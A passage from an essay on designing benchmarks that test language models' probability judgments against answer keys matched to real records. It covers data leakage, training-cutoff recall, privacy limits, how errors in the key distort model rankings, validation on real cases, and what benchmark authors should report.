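Some clues come from details recorded after the scenario's date. Suppose the lender's system keeps a running count of late payments and the designer reads that count today. A firm that fell 90 days behind on monthly payments has missed about three of them, so every defaulter now has at least three late payments. If the designer searches for firms with "at most one late payment", the results will exclude all 32 defaulters, and the answer key for the bakery will be zero. A scenario written directly from a defaulter's record would instead give away the default by mentioning "three late payments".

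Revised data can also leak information about the answers without any obvious mistake. A Google system had reportedly forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions for the 2024/25 season with 11 percent less error than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found that the system had used the corrected counts, while the CDC's forecasters had only the preliminary ones. The two did equally well where the latest count was later revised by no more than 1 percent, but Google's error was 31 percent lower where the revision was more than 25 percent. A revised version of the system later led the rankings in real time, so the problem was in the test and not necessarily in the method.

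A designer can look for such clues by checking when each field last changed and whether any single field predicts the outcome implausibly well. The remedy is to use a copy of the records from the date of the scenario or, if none exists, to drop the fields that may have changed since then.

The way designers choose and word questions can also give away the answers. As discussed earlier, the wording of a rewritten scenario may predict the outcome better than the underlying fields do. The choice of question can be a clue too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a 2025 test that asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was "no". In one published dataset, at least 10 percent of the questions were trivial for similar reasons.

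Questions based on news reports have a related problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues report that even weak classifiers got more than 80 percent of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right.

A designer can find clues like these by removing the facts of the case and checking whether a model or a simple classifier can still predict the answer from the question alone. Choosing the cases before looking at their outcomes prevents most of these clues. For past events, the designer should also keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

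### Real events that the model may already know

An earlier section suggested checking a base-rate key on recent real events, and some tests use real outcomes throughout. In both cases, the events have to be new to the model, which is hard to ensure. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date at which a model's knowledge is supposed to end. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers offer this date as guidance for users and don't guarantee it. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. But when a prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a mid-November meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, though it may have guessed. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Using only events after the model's release date is safer.

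Many testers have instead told models to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), using nine models and 477 forecasting questions. Some questions had been settled before every model's cutoff, and the rest after every cutoff. Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48 percent of this gap overall, but 91 percent on business questions and only 33 percent on politics. The gap that remained was larger for reasoning models than for the others, even though nearly all their written reasoning avoided later events. A tester therefore can't rule out leakage by reading the reasoning.

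Part of the remaining gap may be legitimate. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the answers could not have been in their training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. A model's training data describes the world up to its cutoff, which helps it forecast events soon after the cutoff more than events a year later. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate this advantage from leakage.

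The same problem affects one of Li and colleagues' main checks. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran until about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, had a worse score of 0.204. The two did about equally well on later questions, so general ability doesn't explain the difference. But DeepSeek's training data also included more of the news leading up to these events, which would have helped it even if the data had not included the outcomes. Telling a model to ignore what it has learned is still unreliable, but the 52 percent of the gap that remained after that instruction probably overstates the leakage.

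Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure leakage. One is to look for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the model's cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The other is to subtract the change in accuracy of a comparable model that can't have seen the outcomes. They checked these methods by training two copies of an open model on the same news-style documents, but included the outcomes for only one copy. A single document that stated the outcome improved the Brier score for that question by about 0.01, and sixteen improved it by about 0.04.

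Partial recall reduces a model's squared error by a larger fraction than it moves the answer. If a model moves its answer a fraction *w* of the way from its own estimate to the correct answer, its squared error falls by a fraction 1 − (1 − *w*)². Suppose a model would estimate the bakery's risk at 20 percent, but it partly recalls the correct figure of 8 percent and answers 14 percent. It has moved halfway, and its squared error falls from 0.0144 to 0.0036, or by 75 percent.

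GPT-5.5's Brier advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, the one clear sign of leakage the methods found in leading models. A separate comparison of four leading models, including GPT-5.5, found no significant drop at any model's own cutoff, but it could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. Two good forecasters may differ by less than that, so these methods can't show that a test is clean enough to rank them.

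Search adds another risk because web pages change after publication. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on about 390 settled questions, using date filters to exclude pages published after each question opened. For 41 percent of the questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo, at least one page revealed the answer. One such page was a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 and had since added launches up to 2023. Another was an old article with a sidebar about recent news.

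El Lahib and colleagues took 93 questions for which Google had found a page with a major leak. A model that received only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.24, about what it would get by always answering 50 percent. When it received the pages with major leaks, it scored 0.11. They recommend searching only stored copies of web pages from the right date.

Two other projects try to enforce the cutoff in the model's reasoning. *TEMPO* (2026) trains a model to use only evidence from before a given date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's explanation into claims and dates each one. It found substantial leakage both with ordinary prompts and with unfiltered search. Dating the claims can catch leaked information that the model states, but Li and colleagues' results suggest it will miss other leaks.

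### Scenarios that identify someone

A scenario written from one record can identify a real person or firm. A local reader may recognize a firm, for example, even without its name. An invented bakery that the designer later matches to 400 loans is less likely to do this because it doesn't describe any particular borrower. The 45 patient descriptions in Kopka and colleagues' test are nearly unchanged Reddit posts, so searching for a distinctive phrase may lead to the original post and the physicians' replies, which would threaten both the patient's privacy and the test's validity.

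An answer key can also reveal something about the people who were counted, so data providers often forbid publishing figures for groups below a minimum size, commonly around 5 or 10. This limits how narrowly a designer can match a scenario to records. If each further detail halves the group, the woman with chest pain has about 14 matches after five details and 7 after six. With a minimum of 10, the designer has to stop at five, even if the sixth matters a great deal to her risk.

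A minimum group size doesn't prevent every disclosure. If all 20 members of a group had the outcome, a key of 100 percent shows what happened to each of them. Two keys can also reveal more together than either alone. Suppose one key is 3 defaults among 12 firms, and another is 2 defaults among the 11 of those firms outside a certain town. Subtracting the second from the first shows that the firm in that town defaulted.

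Shrinkage doesn't necessarily hide a small count either. For the 12 food businesses that borrowed to supply other firms, it gave a default rate of 11 percent. If the designer publishes the method and the number of loans, a reader can work out how many defaulted. Two defaults would have given 10 percent and four would have given 13, so there must have been three. Publishing a range instead of the exact rate makes this harder.

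A designer can test whether the sources are identifiable by asking a person or model with search tools to name the person or firm behind a sample of the scenarios. If they succeed, the designer can replace exact values with broader ones, such as "in her forties" for a woman of 43. The designer then has to recount the records using the broader description, so that the answer still fits the text.

### Choosing a remedy

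Four remedies are common, and each leaves some routes open:

| Remedy | Effect on recall | Effect on lookup | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private records | Prevents it, unless someone has published the rates | Prevents it while the files stay closed | Outsiders can't check the answer key |
| Fresh records | Prevents it for models trained earlier | Works until the records appear online | Outcomes take time, and there are few records at first |
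| Altered details | Disrupts memory of particular rows but not of published rates | Makes single records harder to find | The answer may no longer fit the scenario |
| Delayed release of the key | None if the records are already public | Hides the key but not the data behind it | Nobody else can check the scores until the release |

Private records are probably the best choice if the designer can get them. Even a modest barrier may help. Bordt and colleagues found no sign that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had memorized rows from a credit dataset that people must register to download, although both models knew its column names. But when the designer tests a model through a company's servers, the company receives the text of the private scenarios. The designer can save some scenarios for testing later models and let an independent auditor see the records.

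Altering a scenario's details takes less work but can undo its match to the real records. Suppose a scenario describes a bakery with six employees, and its answer of 8 percent comes from records of firms with fewer than ten. The designer can change six employees to eight and keep that answer, but if the bakery has twelve, the designer has to recount using records of larger firms.

Random changes cross these boundaries fairly often. In Kline and colleagues' records, one age band runs from 39 to 50. If a designer randomly moves each patient's age up or down by one, two or three years, about one in six patients in that band will move to another, which may have a very different matched frequency.

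A designer can avoid this by making only changes that keep the scenario in the same class. Such changes may prevent a model from matching the scenario to the bakery's file, but a model that has memorized an 8 percent default rate for small food businesses will still give the right answer, because the rate is the same for every firm in the class. To prevent this, the designer has to move the scenario into a class whose rate nobody has published and find enough records to calculate a new answer.

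## Scoring models and testing the answer key

A benchmark with no leakage can still rank models in the wrong order, because a matched answer key is only an estimate. The harm from an error in the key depends on how far apart the models' answers are and whether the same error affects many scenarios.

### How errors in the key affect a ranking

Let *p* be the probability that a scenario warrants. The matched frequency can miss *p* through noise, the chance error from counting a limited number of records, which has variance *s*². It can also miss through bias, written *b*, which would remain however many records the designer had. Of the five sources of matching error, having too few records causes noise, and the other four mostly cause bias. If a model answers *m*, its expected squared error against the key is

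(*m* − *p* − *b*)² + *s*².

Suppose the correct probability is 10 percent, model A answers 10 percent and model B answers 16 percent.

| Key | A's squared error | B's squared error | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.0036 | A |
| 12% | 0.0004 | 0.0016 | A |
| 13% | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | Tie |
| 15% | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | B |

With the key at 15 percent, the model that was exactly right scores worse than the other. The order changes at 13 percent, halfway between the two models' answers. When one model is right, a bias in the key toward the worse model reverses their order if it is more than half the gap between their answers.

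Noise adds the same amount to both scores on average, so it makes the comparison less certain without favoring either model. This holds only if both models answer the same scenarios. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) warns that a sound scoring rule can misrank forecasts checked against data with different amounts of noise. A frequency of 10 percent from 20 records has a noise variance of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 20 = 0.0045, which is more than B's entire penalty of 0.0036. A perfect model tested on scenarios like that would look worse than B tested on scenarios with thousands of matches. The designer can correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the noise variance from each squared error. For a frequency *k* from *n* records, the estimate is *k*(1 − *k*)/(*n* − 1).

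Noise in the answer key also gives an advantage to a model that has memorized the matched records, because its answers contain the same chance errors as the key.

### Why single outcomes need about 400 cases

The designer could instead score A and B on real cases, each with an outcome of 0 or 1. These outcomes have no matching bias, but luck affects every one of them. Suppose the cases are independent and each has a 10 percent chance of the outcome. The difference between the models on one case is B's squared error minus A's:

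- If the outcome doesn't occur, the difference is 0.16² − 0.10² = 0.0156, in A's favor.
- If it occurs, the difference is 0.84² − 0.90² = −0.1044, in B's favor.

On average, A leads by 0.9 × 0.0156 − 0.1 × 0.1044 = 0.0036. The two possible values of A's lead on a single case are 0.12 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.12 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.036, or ten times the average lead. Over *n* cases, the standard error of the average lead is 0.036/√*n*. The average lead of 0.0036 equals two standard errors when √*n* = 20, or *n* = 400.

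If model A gives the correct probability *p* and model B is off by *d*, A's expected lead reaches two standard errors at 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² cases. When that number is 400, A will be ahead about 98 percent of the time after 400 cases, but its lead will reach two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that half to 80 percent takes about 800 cases.

A matched frequency depends much less on luck than a single outcome does. Holzmann and Klar (2021), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, prove that replacing an outcome with an unbiased stand-in leaves the expected difference between two forecasts' scores unchanged, and that a less noisy stand-in makes that difference easier to detect. Their example is price volatility, which nobody can observe directly. They simulated 1,000 days of forecasts by four methods, one of which matched the process that generated the prices. When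 they scored the forecasts against each day's squared price change, the correct method led by 0.8 to 1.0 standard errors. When they used price changes measured every five minutes on the same days, it led by 3.5 to 4.0.

For A and B, a key based on 100 independent records per scenario has a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.3 for a single outcome. Four such scenarios, each with its own records, therefore distinguish the models as well as 400 single outcomes do, but they also use 400 outcomes. Matching lets a designer apply existing recorded outcomes to a new scenario, but it doesn't create information about the models.

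All of this depends on the stand-in being unbiased. The same condition applies to the proxy scoring rules in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), which score forecasts against an estimated probability. If the key is 15 percent when the correct answer is 10, B leads by an expected 0.0024 per scenario, and adding scenarios makes the wrong result look more certain.

Recorded outcomes can also be biased. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) explains that a proper scoring rule favors the forecast that fits the recorded data, which may differ from the truth. If 10 percent of patients have a condition but the hospital misses a tenth of those cases, a model that answers 9 percent will score better than one that correctly answers 10 percent.

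### When a large benchmark is no better than a small one

Over many scenarios, a bias in the key changes a ranking only if it tends to be in the same direction as the differences between the models' answers. Suppose every key is 5 points too high. If B answers 6 points above A on every scenario, B wins. If B is 6 points above A on half the scenarios and 6 points below on the other half, the bias helps B as often as it hurts, and A keeps its full lead of 0.0036. A key that is too high throughout distorts the comparison most when one model is generally more pessimistic than another.

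Image benchmarks show the same pattern. POPE tests whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, and its labeling errors are mostly in one direction. After *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels, some of the top-scoring models on POPE's main measure fell to the bottom of the ranking.

Corrections often change much less than that. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) reports that better tests for the coding benchmark HumanEval cut models' scores by up to 19 to 29 percent, but their ranking hardly changed, and the few reversals were between nearly equal models. It argues that label errors disturb rankings only in particular circumstances, such as when models have trained on data with the same errors. A bias shared by many answers is another such circumstance, and it is common in matched keys. For example, all the answers may come from one lender whose borrowers were unusually safe, or 50 scenarios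 may belong to one class of 400 loans, so that a single sampling error of about 1.4 points affects all 50 answers.

The approximation used earlier for years from the same country also applies here. If the errors in any two keys have a correlation of *r*, then *N* scenarios are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) scenarios with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 scenarios are equivalent to about 7, 1,000 are equivalent to about 10, and no number is equivalent to more than 10. A larger test still reduces the effect of random variation in the models' answers, but beyond a few dozen scenarios it does little to reduce the effect of errors in the keys.

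*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 37 percent of the reference answers are wrong in the public development set of BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. At that rate, a lead of 5 points or less is unreliable, and nobody can confidently rank the top system above the next 20. The rankings suggest that BIRD's hidden test set may contain similar errors. If it does, testing on those questions as well would not settle the order.

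To see how much sampling error the scenarios share, a designer can resample the records a few thousand times, recalculate every answer key each time and count how often the models' ranking changes. Resampling only the scenarios, as benchmark authors usually do, treats the key as exact. Resampling records from one lender can't show whether that lender is unusual, which takes a second source of records.

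### Ranges, weights and several keys

Scoring answers against a range can allow for error in the key. An answer inside the range scores zero, and an answer outside it scores the squared distance to the nearer end. If the key for the bakery's chance of default is 5 to 11 percent, answers of 7 and 10 percent tie, while an answer of 20 percent scores 0.09² = 0.0081. Averaging a model's squared error over all the plausible keys doesn't allow for error in this way, because it ranks models exactly as scoring against the average key would. The two scores differ only by a constant.

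Ranges can also be used to check whether a ranking would change if all the keys were too high or too low together. A designer can score the models with every key at the top of its range, then again with every key at the bottom. If model A has a lower squared error than model B both times, it also leads when the keys shift together to any point in between, because the difference between the two models' squared errors changes linearly as the keys move.

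Weighting scenarios by the precision of their keys also helps, if done carefully. If noise were the only problem, the best weight would be 1/*s*². But a frequency of 1 percent has a much smaller variance than a frequency of 50 percent from the same number of records, so it would get 25 times the weight. A frequency of zero would appear to have no variance and would get infinite weight. The designer can prevent this by adding an allowance for bias to each variance. An allowance of 3 percentage points adds 0.0009 to each variance, and with 100 records per key, the ratio falls from 25 to about 3.4. The weights still favor common types of cases, so it's worth publishing the unweighted scores too.

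If a scenario states the loss from each mistake, a designer can score decisions as well as probabilities. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure how much greater the expected loss is from a model's decision than from the best one. They split this difference into the part caused by a wrong probability and the part caused by a decision that doesn't follow from the model's own probability. An error in the answer key affects the result only if it moves the correct probability across the threshold for acting.

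Some tests use people to judge whether a written response agrees with the key. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for how their mistakes affect scores. If graders accept 95 percent of correct responses and 10 percent of wrong ones, a model that is right 90 percent of the time scores 86.5 percent, and one that is right 80 percent of the time scores 78 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.5, but the models stay in the same order as long as the graders' error rates are the same for both. Graders who are more lenient toward fluent writing could reverse the order if the less accurate model writes more fluently.

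The simplest precaution is to publish scores under several answer keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) did this for part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures chosen because earlier models failed on them. Accepting both the original and corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. Accepting only corrected labels, on the pictures that had them, raised it from 64.3 to 65.3 percent. The change in accuracy depends heavily on the rule, but under the stricter rule no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

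Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, compared two answer keys made from the same expert opinions on medical images. One recorded the majority verdict and the other the share of experts who saw a finding, so a vote of six to four became 0.6 instead of 1. Switching to shares often changed which model ranked first. The new rankings were also more stable when the researchers resampled the opinions. They recommend releasing the separate opinions, publishing both sets of scores and commenting on any changes in rank. For a matched key, the equivalent is to release the counts behind each frequency where privacy rules allow.

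### Testing the key on real cases

Before giving the scenarios to any model, a designer can test the matching on real cases with known outcomes. The designer sets aside some of these cases, hides their outcomes and has someone use the whole file, including any notes, to write each one up in the style of the invented scenarios. A second person then codes the attributes from the text, and the matching procedure finds an answer in the remaining records. If the procedure is calibrated, about 10 percent of the cases with answers near 10 percent will have had the outcome.

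A match that ignores important details can still pass this test if the designer picks the hidden cases at random from the same files. Those details are just as common in the remaining records, so the matched frequencies will be roughly right on average. The hidden cases should therefore come from a later year or another place, which exposes population shift. They should also include enough cases with the kinds of details that the invented scenarios emphasize. For the bakery, the designer would look for owners with long experience in the trade and check calibration among them separately.

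If the true rate is 10 percent, a bias of 3 points equals two standard errors when the designer has 400 hidden cases. Separating A from B on real outcomes takes the same number, because a bias of half the gap between the models reverses their order, and finding a bias that small takes as many outcomes as comparing the models directly. A designer with 400 suitable cases could therefore score A and B on those instead. Checking the key is worthwhile when the designer needs something real cases can't provide, such as versions of a scenario that differ in one detail.

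A key that gave every scenario the overall base rate would pass a calibration test, so calibration alone is not enough. The key's Brier score on the hidden cases should also be clearly better than the base rate's, and at least as good as the scores of the models it will grade.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested a different kind of prediction in a similar way in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They gave new models the openings of real past conversations and measured how often the responses contained various kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the rates after release. For 11 of the 20, the predictions were more accurate than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, but they were no more accurate on average. The worst prediction was too low by a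 factor of 21.

Williams and colleagues then changed one part of the procedure at a time to find the source of the errors. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product, not from changes in what people asked. A designer can separate the sources of matching errors the same way, by matching the hidden cases once with attributes from their files and once with attributes coded from the text. Comparing the two results shows how much error the coding adds.

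### Other checks on the key

Simulated worlds such as those in ProbabilityBench provide the exact probability, which real cases never do. Sun and colleagues use two others that resemble real problems more closely. HailFinder is a network of 56 weather variables that experts designed for forecasting severe storms. SimSUM is a set of simulated patients, each with a table of symptoms and a clinical note written by AI. The matching test suggested earlier for simulated companies would also work with these patients and check the reading of the notes as well as the counting.

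An exact answer can still depend on an unstated assumption. In their simplest test, Sun and colleagues gave models tables of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features. They calculated the answer key as if only the number of features present mattered. When they recalculated the key from the same tables, taking into account which features were present, the models' measured errors fell. The models had probably taken this into account too, as exact matching also does.

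Having two teams match the same scenarios independently shows how much the answers depend on the teams' choices. Each team should select its own attributes, code the text and decide how to handle scarce matches. If the teams' answers typically differ by 4 points, each team's choices contribute an error of about 4/√2, or 2.8 points. The true error may be larger, because any flaws in the files that both teams use affect both sets of answers.

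People rechecking an answer key can still miss many errors. The BIRD team ran a year-end review with five doctoral students and engineers from industry, but they did not change 47 of the 68 wrong answers that Zhou and colleagues had found in a random sample.

Experts are more useful if the designer asks them to compare a scenario with the attributes used for matching, list the details the match ignored and say whether each makes the outcome more or less likely, than if the designer only asks whether the answer looks right. For the bakery, the owner's supermarket experience and the café chain's promise both suggest a lower risk than the 8 percent from the matched records. The pattern across scenarios matters more than any single opinion. If most of the ignored details in a test are reassuring, because the author likes to write about capable people, the risks in the answer key are probably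 too high overall.

Models' answers can reveal further problems with the test. Zhou and colleagues' system finds questions on which several models from different developers agree with one another but not with the reference answer. If four models were each right 65 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, all four would be wrong on only 1.5 percent of questions. Real models make many of the same mistakes, as they did with the patient with a cough, so their agreement is a reason to recheck the reference answer but not to replace it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also uses response patterns to flag suspicious items. The most common fault it found was an answer that met the benchmark's construction rule but wasn't the better answer. A frequency matched according to the rule, but without accounting for an obvious warning sign, would be a similar fault.

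Designers often make a test harder by keeping the scenarios on which models score worst. This also keeps the scenarios whose answer keys are wrong.

### Do the scores predict performance on real cases?

An accurate key doesn't guarantee that a model with a good score will do well in practice. The classic evidence on invented cases concerns doctors. In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), 20 physicians at two US veterans' hospitals each saw eight actors who came to their clinics unannounced and pretended to be ill. The physicians also answered written vignettes of the same cases. On average, they took 76.2 percent of the recommended steps with the actors, 71.0 percent on the vignettes and 65.6 percent according to the medical records of the visits. UCSF (2004) reported that a follow-up at four sites found the same order, with scores of 73, 68 and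 63 percent.

The vignettes were therefore closer to observed practice than the records were. This is a reason not to treat medical records as a full account of what happened, but it only modestly supports using invented scenarios, because the actors' illnesses were invented too and the scores measured what doctors do, not how well they judge probabilities. Similar averages also don't show that the doctors who scored best on the vignettes did best in the clinic.

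Political scientists have made a closer comparison with real decisions. Until 2003, some Swiss towns held secret ballots on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked 1,979 citizens from such towns to judge invented applicants with the same kinds of attributes. They compared 21 effects in the survey with those in the real votes, such as the increase in the chance of rejection when an applicant came from Turkey instead of the Netherlands. They also ran one version of the survey with students and staff at a university in Zurich.

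| How respondents saw the applicants | Average error in the effects | Largest error | Correlation with real rejection votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two side by side in a table | 2 points | 9 points | 0.44 |
| One at a time in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 0.26 |
| Two side by side, with a forced choice (university sample) | 7 points | 28 points | 0.13 |

An estimate based on the real votes had a correlation of 0.58, and the best design came fairly close to that. The paragraph format looked most like the real leaflets, but responses to it didn't show the large penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. Hainmueller and colleagues think many respondents weren't paying attention, since 72 percent of those who saw one paragraph at a time accepted every applicant.

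Even the best design predicted that voters would reject only 21 percent of the real applicants, when they actually rejected 37 percent. If AI models behave similarly, invented scenarios will be better for finding out which details influence a model than for predicting how often it will answer yes in practice.

Medical AI studies report large drops in scores between invented and realistic tests. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 benchmarks and found scores of 84 to 90 percent on exam-style questions but 45 to 69 percent on tests meant to resemble practice. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) describes BRIDGE, a benchmark built from real clinical text. The best model scored 44.8 percent on it, after scoring up to 92 percent on exams. But BRIDGE includes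 tasks, such as billing codes, that exams don't cover. These gaps show that the realistic tests are harder, but not whether the models that do best on exams also do best in practice.

Gong and colleagues cite a more comparable result, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82 percent on written vignettes, which supply the information up front, to 62.7 percent when models had to get it through conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people, some of whom could consult a language model. Nature Asia (2026) reports that in a sample of 30 conversations, participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes misled them. The researchers concluded that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations predict these problems. The models tested,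 including GPT-4o, are now old, but newer models also depend on what people tell them.

Simulated users reproduce only part of this difficulty. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulated users were more cooperative and gave more information at the start. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), AI agents caused 48.9 percent of the failures in tests with simulated users, whereas users caused 62.2 percent of the failures in tests with real people. A developer who saw only the simulated results might try to fix the wrong problem.

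*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) tested models on 60 scenarios with both AI patients and clinicians playing the same patients. A base model's scores in the two settings had a correlation of 0.68. For a model trained in the simulation, the correlation was 0.43. Training a model in a simulation may weaken the link between its scores there and its performance with people, although the margins of error overlap.

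Williams and colleagues offer the most encouraging evidence. When a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, replaying ordinary conversations had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. Replaying prompts selected because they had caused trouble before predicted it 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. Both sets came from real users, so the main difference was how the researchers chose the cases. Kopka and colleagues' symptom-checker results also changed with the mix of cases.

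None of these studies tests invented scenarios that use matched frequencies as answers. A designer could do so by scoring the same models on those scenarios and on real cases from the same kind of records, then comparing the rankings. A clear result would require many models. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77.

### What benchmark authors should report

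Gong and colleagues could not fully assess 10 of their 39 benchmarks because the authors had left out too much about their methods. For a benchmark with matched answers, readers need to know:

- who collected the records, when and where, which version the authors used, and how the records define the outcome and its time limit;
- the rule for choosing the reference class, and whether the authors fixed it before seeing any model's answers;
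- the number of matching records and outcomes for each scenario, or a range where privacy rules forbid exact counts;
- the plausible range for each answer, and which errors it covers;
- the details in each scenario that the match ignored, with experts' views on which way they push the answer;
- how many scenarios the authors dropped for lack of matches, and how those differed from the rest;
- which scenarios share a reference class or a source of records;
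- how well the matching procedure predicted hidden real outcomes, on how many cases, and how a plain base rate did on the same cases;
- what the authors did to prevent leakage, and which models could have seen the records;
- scores under every defensible key, with and without weights, and any changes in rank;
- which pairs of models the test can't separate once the error in the key is included;
- any comparison between scores on the scenarios and performance on real cases, or a statement that nobody has made one.
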